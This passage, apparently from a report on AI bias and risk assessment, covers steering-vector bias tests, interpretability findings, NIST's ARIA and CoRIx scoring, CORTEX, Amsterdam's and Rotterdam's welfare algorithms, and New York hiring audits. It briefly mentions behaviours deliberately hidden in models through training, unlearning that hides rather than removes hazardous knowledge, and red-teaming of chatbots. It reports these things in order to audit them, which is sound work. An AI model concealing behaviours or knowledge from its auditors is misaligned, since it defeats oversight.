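Cyberey and colleagues stress that the two vectors always agree on the direction of bias in convictions, while the input tests sometimes contradict each other. The vectors' agreement shows reliability more than validity. For Saul-7B, they differ widely on the size of the bias, which the researchers suggest is because the vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

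More seriously, every model convicted Black defendants 6 to 15 points less often when the prompt stated their race, while steering indicated the reverse. The models may well treat an explicit mention of race differently from a dialect, perhaps because developers have trained them to be careful about explicit mentions. In that case, both results are real but measure different things. A deployed system whose files state each defendant's race would probably produce results closer to the second column, and one that reads only transcripts would probably be closer to the first, though neither column has a value near 19.66.

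### From internal sensitivity to harm

A steering vector may represent more than the concept it is named after. The dialect sentences differ in spelling, formality and source as well as in the race they suggest, so steering a model with the "race" vector could partly make the text seem more informal. Cyberey and colleagues deliberately included stereotyped traits and occupations when they built the gender vector, because a model can discriminate through those too. A high score might therefore mean that the model responds to a trait such as caution, which could be relevant to repaying a loan. They also found that a model associated many sentences with a different group from the one in the original label.

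The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction. The researchers cite evidence that some features need several dimensions, and acknowledge that a single line from Black to white, or from masculine to feminine, greatly simplifies race and gender.

Even a pure gender vector would measure only what a model could do, while the harm depends on what it does with real applications. Suppose Llama's score of −5.11 is correct, and women's loan profiles at one bank average *λ* = 0.1 and men's −0.1, because profiles without names contain only faint clues. The difference in predicted risk would be 0.2 × 5.11, or about one percentage point, which would change the outcome only for people very close to the cut-off. If the bank's forms included names and pronouns, the distance between the averages, and the harm, could be several times larger. To estimate the risk, an auditor would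 need to measure where real applicants fall along the vector and count the decisions that change. Extreme values of *λ* may also put the model in states that no real profile produces, a weakness SHAP shares when it uses artificial inputs.

Karvonen and Marks's intervention supports a firmer conclusion because they started from a difference in the models' outputs. The difference nearly disappeared when they neutralised the race direction, which is good evidence that something along that direction was causing it. Neutralising an unrelated direction in the same way would be a useful control, since any large enough disturbance might also reduce the difference. Steering without an observed difference is more useful for finding possible biases to test. In the credit task, it suggested a bias in Llama, and the test with names confirmed that ordinary inputs could trigger it.

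### How well researchers understand model internals

Whether an auditor can trust a direction inside a model depends partly on how models organise information, and researchers revised their views on this in 2026. The basic unit is the *neuron*, which produces one number for each word or part of a word. Early researchers hoped to give each neuron a meaning, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead of the original neurons.

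In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged the need for sparse autoencoders in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior on a simple grammatical task.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output.) Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. He calls the new audits preliminary and warns that the percentages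 depend on how strongly a neuron must fire to count and on what counts as one job.

Other researchers disputed how much this means. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because someone could know what most of the parts do and still not understand how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

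Further experiments in November mostly supported the narrower claim about neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a model in which only some groups of neurons are active for any given word. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those groups increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, this test used random text for comparison, which made it easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects.

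*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done for an Anthropic fellowship, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B helps produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automated description doesn't mention "John". An auditor who searched such descriptions for words about race or sex could miss relevant neurons in the same way. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

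Size is one reason for caution, because larger models may take more work to understand even if they contain more readable parts. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 downloadable models using the same 2.9% limit on added error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

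Steering vectors may also change concepts they were not meant to change. They generally act on the *residual stream*, the running total of information that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models probably represent concepts in the residual stream as directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles, though they probably do not pack concepts together in their neurons. If so, a push along a gender direction would slightly change other concepts too, however carefully an auditor built the vector. Linsefors argues from how models ought to work and does not measure how much the concepts overlap.

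Practical tools are improving. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words, which would be too slow for routine audits of whole résumés. By November 2026, Shone and Dunlap were using an AI agent to help select relevant neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained vectors did, and helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model through further training. An auditor would need to repeat such tests for race and sex before relying on these tools to find discrimination.

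Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Karvonen and Marks used a different technique, so their repair may not have the same fault. Still, a firm that adopts it should keep running paired tests with signals that the repair did not target, such as clubs, dialects or gaps in employment.

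## Combining tests, expert judgements and user reports into one measure

Assessing a system in several ways produces results in different units. For the résumé ranker, these might be a disparate impact ratio, two experts' opinions of its explanations and forty recruiters' answers to a questionnaire. A manager deciding whether to keep the ranker will probably want a single answer. To give one, the assessor has to put the results on one scale and decide how much a good result can offset a bad one. Suppose a chatbot's users rate the risk of a recipe containing peanut oil at 2 out of 10, and an allergy specialist rates it at 8. The average of 5 matches neither opinion and hides the likely reason they differ, which is that the users didn't notice the peanut oil.

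NIST's Measure function calls for several kinds of evidence but doesn't specify how to combine them. NIST has since tried one method in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) research programme.

### The ARIA pilot

Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that showing that a model produces a certain output is only a first step. An assessor also needs to know whether anyone will see that output, how they will interpret it, what they will do and what will happen as a result. ARIA therefore studies people's conversations with working applications.

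In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report that five organisations entered seven applications in the pilot. Each was a chatbot that addressed one or more of three scenarios, which are harmless substitutes for more serious risks.

| Scenario | What an ordinary user wants | Risk it stands in for | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without its plot twists | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information | 3 |
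| Meal Planner | Meals that suit the user's diet | Failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias | 8 |
| Pathfinder | Help with planning a trip | False statements made confidently | 5 |

Each application went through three kinds of testing. In *model testing*, an engineer submitted the fixed prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting the meal planner to suggest an ingredient the user had ruled out. In *field testing*, ordinary users planned a meal or a trip of their own. Withholding information that the application was allowed to give also broke the rules, so an application that refused every request would not pass.

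Red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators answered set questions about the conversations. NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 conversations. Of these annotations, 964 concerned risks and broken rules, while only 62 concerned how the conversation went.

### Measurement trees

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the *measurement tree*, the structure that NIST uses to combine these answers. The data are at the bottom, and each node above them summarises the nodes directly below it. The designer chooses a summary function for each node, such as a mean or a maximum. Suppose one node covers the values 1 and 3, another covers 2 and 2, and a top node summarises both. If every node takes the mean, all three nodes get 2. If every node takes the maximum, the lower nodes get 3 and 2, and the top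 gets 3.

A reader can trace the top score down to the answers behind it, which is impossible with an ordinary index that reports only a total. The tree also shows the designer's choices, so others can dispute them.

Two trees can be ranked only if they have the same structure and the same summary functions, and if each function produces values that have an order. (A node could also produce a written summary, which has none.) One tree then ranks at or below another if its value is no higher at every node:

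tree 1 ≤ tree 2 when *F*₁(*k*) ≤ *F*₂(*k*) for every node *k*

Suppose one meal planner scores 2, 3 and 4 on the three kinds of testing, and another scores 3, 4 and 5. If the first also scores lower at every node further down the tree, it has the lower risk. If the second scores 3, 2 and 5 instead, neither tree ranks above the other, because the second planner now scores lower on the second kind of testing. The maximums are still 4 and 5, so comparing only them would give a ranking that the full trees do not support.

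This is likely to happen often. In the pilot, the TV application scored higher than the travel application on all three kinds of testing, but annotators gave it a lower score for broken rules in field testing (3.26 compared with 3.42). Their trees therefore could not have been ranked even if the two applications had performed the same task.

### The meal planner's score

NIST's measure, the *Contextual Robustness Index* (CoRIx), runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean greater risk. The pilot's example trees cover only validity and reliability, meaning roughly whether the application consistently does what it is supposed to do.

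Answers first have to be converted to the common scale, and the published figures fit a simple conversion. A user who rates the application's helpfulness at 6 out of 7 would contribute 10 × (7 − 6)/6, or 1.67, which is the meal planner's published score for that question. On another question, users chose from four levels of agreement with a statement that the application gave them information that conflicted with their diet. "Disagree" would convert to 3.33, which also matches the published score. A score of 3.33 could therefore mean that the typical user disagreed, but not strongly, rather than that a third of users got unsuitable meals.

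For the fixed prompts, annotators' answers produced five scores: 9.00 for not operating as claimed, 7.00 for failing to address the request, 5.33 for broken rules, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for likely user dissatisfaction. Their mean is:

(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

The same process gives the rest of the tree.

| Kind of testing | Annotators | Testers' own ratings | Combined |
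|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 6.30 | None collected | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

The published total of 6.30 must be the maximum of the three combined scores, because their mean is 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the pilot used a maximum at the top level and means below it, except for field testers' ratings, where it used medians.

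### How the summary functions affect the result

Taking the maximum at the top level prevents good results in two kinds of testing from cancelling out a bad result in the third, but the total then ignores the other two. For example, the meal planner's field-testing score could rise from 2.80 to 6.29 without changing its total. The totals for the three example applications also come from different kinds of testing: red teaming for the travel planner (2.88), field testing for the TV application (4.29) and fixed prompts for the meal planner.

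Using the maximum score as the total also tends to exaggerate it when the scores are uncertain. Suppose an application's true score is 4 in all three kinds of testing, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The mean of the three measurements will average 4, while the largest will average about 4.85. The kind of testing with the least data usually has the largest error, so it is the most likely to inflate the total.

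At the lower levels, averaging gives some questions much more influence than others. In red teaming, expert annotators' judgement of whether the meal planner broke its rules is one of eight items that together make up half of the score, so its weight is 1/16. Testers' ratings of how relevant the answers were are one of only two items in the other half, so their weight is 1/4. Relevance, as judged by the people attacking the system, therefore counts four times as much as an expert's finding that the system broke a rule, which in this scenario could mean suggesting nuts to someone with an allergy. These weights follow from the number of questions in each group, and nobody seems to have chosen them deliberately. NIST plans to explore explicit weighting.

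Another problem is that the median can hide an extreme score on one question. The field testers' scores on the five questions were 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, with a median of 2.03. The 3.33 is for information that conflicted with the user's diet. If every tester had strongly agreed that this had happened, that score would be 10, but the median would still be 2.03. The field-testing score would then rise only if annotators had noticed the conflicts too. A median is sensible for summarising many people's replies to one question, because it limits the effect of a few eccentric answers. It makes less sense across different questions, because the extreme value may be the one that matters.

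### Limits of the pilot's scores

The highest of the three scores rests on eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Five are worded as replies in a conversation, opening with phrases such as "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant". The last asks whether the ingredients should include cheese, which an application could hardly answer well without the earlier messages. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the scores come from small samples and suggest that the prompts may not reflect how people plan meals. They also consider that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed. The score of 6.30 would be too high if the prompts are unrepresentative, and the score of 2.80 would be too low if users missed faults. The tree alone cannot show which explanation is right.

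Annotators' judgements needed calibration. Before calibration, annotators answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times when asked whether an application had broken a rule, and could not decide in another 111 cases. The calibrated set has 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers, so the share of "yes" among definite answers fell from 29% to 18%. Some of the fall may come from a different mix of dialogues, since the second set is much smaller. Still, a gap this large matters when broken rules are a central item in the tree.

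One item, the annotators' score for low-value information, hardly varied between the three applications. In field testing it was 7.41 for the travel planner and 7.42 for each of the other two, and in red teaming it was 4.69 for all three. Three chatbots doing different tasks are unlikely to be so similar, so the item may well reflect how the annotators used the scale, or how NIST calculated the score, more than the applications themselves. It is nonetheless the highest field-testing score in the meal planner's tree.

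NIST also matched the questions to the construct after testing. This makes it easier, even for honest researchers, to pick questions that suit the results. NIST says future evaluations can do the matching at the design stage.

The pilot's scores have no confidence intervals, because NIST has not yet developed a way to carry uncertainty up the tree. Greenberg and colleagues mention 19 field testers. Even if all of them had used the meal planner and none had received an unsafe recipe, the true rate could be as high as 15%. Greenberg and colleagues are considering the bootstrap, among other options, which would give a range for the total and show how often each kind of testing supplied the maximum.

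For these reasons, Greenberg and colleagues advise against comparing the three applications' scores, which also come from different tasks. The meal planner scored 6.30 and the travel planner 2.88, but this does not show that the meal planner is riskier.

### Adding fairness and explanation

The law firm Fenwick reported in 2024 that NIST planned ten dimensions for CoRIx, including the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI from NIST's risk framework. Fairness and explainability are among those seven, but the pilot's trees have no branch for either.

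An average over all testers can hide a problem that mostly affects a small group. Suppose a meal planner gives unsuitable recipes to 2% of vegetarians and 20% of people with coeliac disease. If nine in ten testers are vegetarians and the rest have coeliac disease, the average is 3.8%, which seems low. A fairness branch of the tree would therefore need a separate node for each group, and a node above them that takes the largest rate or the difference between rates. It would also need many more than 19 testers. The Meal Planner scenario is meant to represent harmful bias, but the pilot's questions concern whether each user got a suitable meal and do not compare groups.

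Averaging would be especially misleading for explanations. If users find an explanation clear and give it a risk score of 1, but a faithfulness test gives it a risk score of 9, the mean of 5 makes the explanation look mediocre when it is persuasive but wrong.

### ARIA in 2026

NIST does not seem to have published results from a second round. In June 2026, the programme's resources page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed only pilot materials. It did not include the dialogue data that NIST had promised in *AI Evaluations* for a follow-up challenge, so outsiders could not recalculate the trees with other summary functions.

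NIST has instead produced guidance for organisations that want to run their own evaluations. In August it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing a customised assessment, and took comments until 6 October. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) On 18 September it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

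### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, build a composite score from past failures instead of new tests. They sorted reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as leaks of personal data. Each group gets a likelihood *L* from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks against the others, and an impact *I* from 1 to 5. A formula turns the two into a severity between 0 and 1:

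*U* = 1 − e^(−3 × *L* × *I* / 25)

The final score adds five ratings of the setting, also between 0 and 1. They cover the sensitivity of the context (*C*), the level of governance (*G*), technical exposure (*T*), exposure to the public (*E*) and the risk left after safeguards (*R*):

score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

Discriminatory outcomes, with 57 incidents, get the top mark for both likelihood and impact, so *U* is 0.95. For a general-purpose chatbot, the five ratings add 0.4375, and the total is 0.77, the highest of the 29 and "high" on the paper's scale. With the ratings Muhammad and colleagues suggest for a recruitment algorithm, the total would be 0.86, or "critical". CORTEX takes account of context in this way, and it also covers discrimination, which the CoRIx trees do not.

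However, the arithmetic has serious faults. Because the formula adds the ratings instead of multiplying them, a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.44 for the chatbot and 0.53, a "moderate" risk, for the recruitment algorithm. The chatbot's scores can only fall between 0.44 and 0.77, so they can never reach two of the five risk levels, "minimal" and "critical". The curve also flattens for the most severe combinations, although Muhammad and colleagues state that it makes them rise disproportionately. Raising *L* × *I* from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

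The governance rating combines two different things. It is higher for uses that the law regulates strictly, which is a reasonable sign of high stakes. But it is also higher for organisations with externally audited processes, so a firm could raise its risk score by improving its oversight.

Incident counts are a poor measure of likelihood because nobody knows how many times the systems ran without an incident. They also depend on what people notice and report. Excessive trust caused by a system's interface has only two incidents and a likelihood of zero, perhaps because people who trust a system too much rarely report it. Schwartz and colleagues say in the ARIA design document that incident data usually lack detail about how a risk materialised and for whom. In CORTEX, Muhammad and colleagues say that they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to a group, but the groups' totals add up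 to 624.

Unlike CoRIx, CORTEX attaches a range to its scores. A simulation varies the likelihood and impact by up to 10% and the other ratings by small amounts, and gives discriminatory outcomes a median score of 0.769 with a standard deviation of 0.011. The standard deviation is this small because the researchers assumed narrow ranges. If they had let likelihood vary by 50%, which would be easy to justify given the data, the spread would have been wider.

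The two methods differ most in the evidence they use. CoRIx uses evidence about a particular application, though not much of it. In CORTEX, two employers with different résumé rankers would start with the same likelihood of discrimination, even if one had tested its ranker thoroughly and found no gap. CORTEX could help an organisation decide what to test first, but it cannot replace the tests.

### One score or several

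Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for these evaluations, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe a complex system. A single number is still useful in practice, because an organisation with fifty AI systems cannot study fifty full trees every month, and a top score can help it decide which systems to look at first. When the score is used this way, a false alarm takes up some staff time, so a maximum is a reasonable choice even though it tends to exaggerate.

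A composite score is much harder to defend as the basis for approving a system, because some harms should not be offset by anything else. No amount of user satisfaction makes up for a recipe that could kill someone. An assessor can set a separate limit for each harm of this kind. For the meal planner, the assessor might limit the rate of unsafe recipes among users who state an allergy, and report the rate with the number of tests and a confidence interval. Unlike a composite score of 6.30, this rate has a clear meaning, and an organisation can multiply it by the number of those users to estimate harm.

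An organisation that uses a composite score for approval must set its own pass mark, because ARIA is not a certification programme. GovCIO Media & Research reports that later versions will let agencies and industries tailor scores to their own risk tolerance. This flexibility is useful, but it also lets an organisation choose a formula because its system passes under it. With a pass mark of 5, the meal planner fails if the top of the tree takes the maximum of the scores below it, and passes if it takes their mean. The organisation should therefore fix the formula and the pass mark before testing begins, and report whether another reasonable formula would have changed the decision.

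## Assessments of systems in public use

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city wrote down a definition of fairness, measured its caseworkers' bias, consulted outsiders and tried the model on live applications. Few public bodies have tested a system so thoroughly, but the city still could not defend it. The case is well documented because officials answered a records request from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

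### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to an investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the first reading, send fewer people for investigation and find problems with a larger share of those it sent. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

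Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model that let people see how each feature changed the score. It used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for further investigation.

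The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The city admitted that staff had labelled cases partly by subjective judgement, so the model could learn their prejudices. Staff had also labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

#### Who approved it and who objected

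The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer features and drop age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that using an algorithm on applicants was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

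The council objected to scoring people at all, and no fairness metric could have settled that objection, because metrics compare how a scoring system treats different people. Elected city councillors had even less influence, since they learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

#### The definition of fairness

The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model.

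| Measure | Wrongly flagged people as a share of | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | All applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Applicants the model flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Selection rate | (Everyone flagged, as a share of all applicants) | 34.58% | 53.04% |

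The first three rows have the same numerator, yet they disagree about the size of the gap and even its direction. On the city's measure, applicants without Dutch nationality were 29% worse off. But among people with nothing to investigate, they were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants. The two measures are related by:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group with nothing to investigate

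The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of other applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had lowered the false positive share for other applicants to 13.70%, it would have met its own definition of fairness, but their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

The city's choice is defensible if the aim is to limit the total burden on each community, but it gives less protection to an honest applicant from a group in which staff find many problems. If staff judge foreign applicants too harshly, the false positive share also looks better than it is, because some wrongly flagged people are counted as correct detections.

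#### Reweighting the data

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. When the city ran the same test on its caseworkers, it found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

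To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western cases, 50 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western cases, 60 of them investigation-worthy. A common method gives the investigation-worthy cases a weight of 1.1 if they are Western and 0.92 if they are non-Western. The other cases get 0.9 if they are Western and 1.125 if they are non-Western. Investigation-worthy cases then make up 55% of each group's weighted total, so the model has less reason to use features that distinguish the groups.

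On the old applications, this almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The disparity also widened for full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked for this, because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

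Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned about a similar problem. He wrote that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

#### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

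The rise in investigations is the easier result to explain. Suppose a model flags 80% of the cases that deserve investigation and 20% of those that do not. If half of all cases deserve investigation, as in the training data, 80% of the flags are correct. If only 7% do, the model flags 24% of all cases, and 23% of the flags are correct. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was therefore too low and that raising it would have fixed the problem.

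Nobody has explained the reversal of the bias well. The reweighting may have overcorrected for a population unlike the training data, and chance may have contributed. Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence interval for the 22%. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.98 to 1.52, which just includes 1, meaning equal rates. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, reasonably said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

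The pilot also made it harder to compare the model with people. The joint story says a human also reviewed each application, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, suggests how both could be true. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application before a full investigation, while income staff handled the others and could still refer them. An officer who knows the model has flagged someone is not judging independently, so this check could not replace the earlier comparison with caseworkers.

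#### Why the city stopped

The team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In November 2023, the official responsible for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot instead. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Stopping a flawed model lowers the risk it poses, but assessors need to keep measuring the process that replaced it to know whether applicants are better off.

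The public record of the project is also misleading. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases. Both claims are based on tests done before the pilot, and readers of the register would not learn that the live results contradicted them.

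Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse Reports, so the journalists wrote tests that the city ran, returning only totals. When the city reran parts of the analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Still, the totals largely agreed with internal reports, and the arrangement let outsiders check real outcomes.

Amsterdam's Smart Check failed even though people could understand how its model worked, but the same may not be true of a language model that reads letters from applicants. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the papers they reviewed on AI in public administration drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support, and it would be easy to make the same mistake when generalizing from Smart Check.

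### Rotterdam's earlier model

According to *rotterdam risk score*, Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* used freedom of information law to obtain the code, the training data and the model. With these, they could alter one detail of a person's record and see how the score changed.

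van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) recount the results. A non-Dutch mother in financial difficulty had one of the highest-risk profiles, and her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the algorithm ranked people partly on their clothing. Language skill is an obvious proxy for ethnicity, and a caseworker's note about clothing is hardly an objective measure of fraud.

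Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The bias in Amsterdam's model is known mainly because the city looked for it. Comparing the two cities' own records would therefore be unfair to Amsterdam, which documented its failures, while Rotterdam has no test results. Tests with altered profiles fill part of this gap by showing which characteristics raise a score. An assessor would also need the results of investigations to find out how often the model wrongly flagged people.

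### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires yearly independent bias audits of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring and promotion. Employers must publish summaries of the audits and notify candidates that they use such a tool.

#### What the audits calculate

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits cover groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample if the tool gives scores. The auditor then reports an impact ratio for each group.

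The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied. The audits also leave out:

- age, disability and pregnancy
- whether the rejected applicants were qualified, so there are no error rates
- groups that make up less than 2% of the data, if the auditor chooses to exclude them
- what recruiters did with the results

The median is a poor substitute for an employer's real cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

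An audit does not have to rely only on the employer's own data. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers, and Gerchick and colleagues suspect that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contain some of the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling can hide local problems, as it did in the pymetrics data. Auditors can also use artificial test data when real data are scarce. One audit in the collection used scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

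#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and the calculations left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's selection rate could be anywhere between:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

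Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.8. If all 20 were women, the true ratio would be between 0.67 (if the tool rejected them all) and 1.0 (if it selected them all).

Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the missing people belonged to a single group. Dividing them in proportion to the known applicants lowers the share to 28%. Either figure is large enough that a ratio slightly above 0.8 is not reassuring unless the reader also knows how many people the audit left out.

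#### Publication and enforcement

Few employers have published bias audits or candidate notices under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring and promotion tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An outsider cannot tell whether the others are ignoring the law or have no covered tool, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision and is therefore covered. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement.

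Employers may also publish selectively. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that the researchers suspect lawyers advise firms to withhold unfavourable audits, since a missing audit carries less legal risk than published evidence of discrimination. However, 53% of audits in the later and larger collection contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so firms do publish some bad results. An audit may cover a dozen groups, some of them tiny, so one low ratio can easily be due to chance.

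In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. They also found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so it would have missed many even if every candidate had known to call. It has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including better training and demonstrations of the tools.

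### Monitoring after launch

A yearly audit describes a system as it was when the auditor collected the data. Amsterdam's pilot shows how quickly results can change, even when the model stays the same. Monitoring means repeating the important measurements while the system is in use. It is harder than testing because applicants, outcomes and staff change at different speeds.

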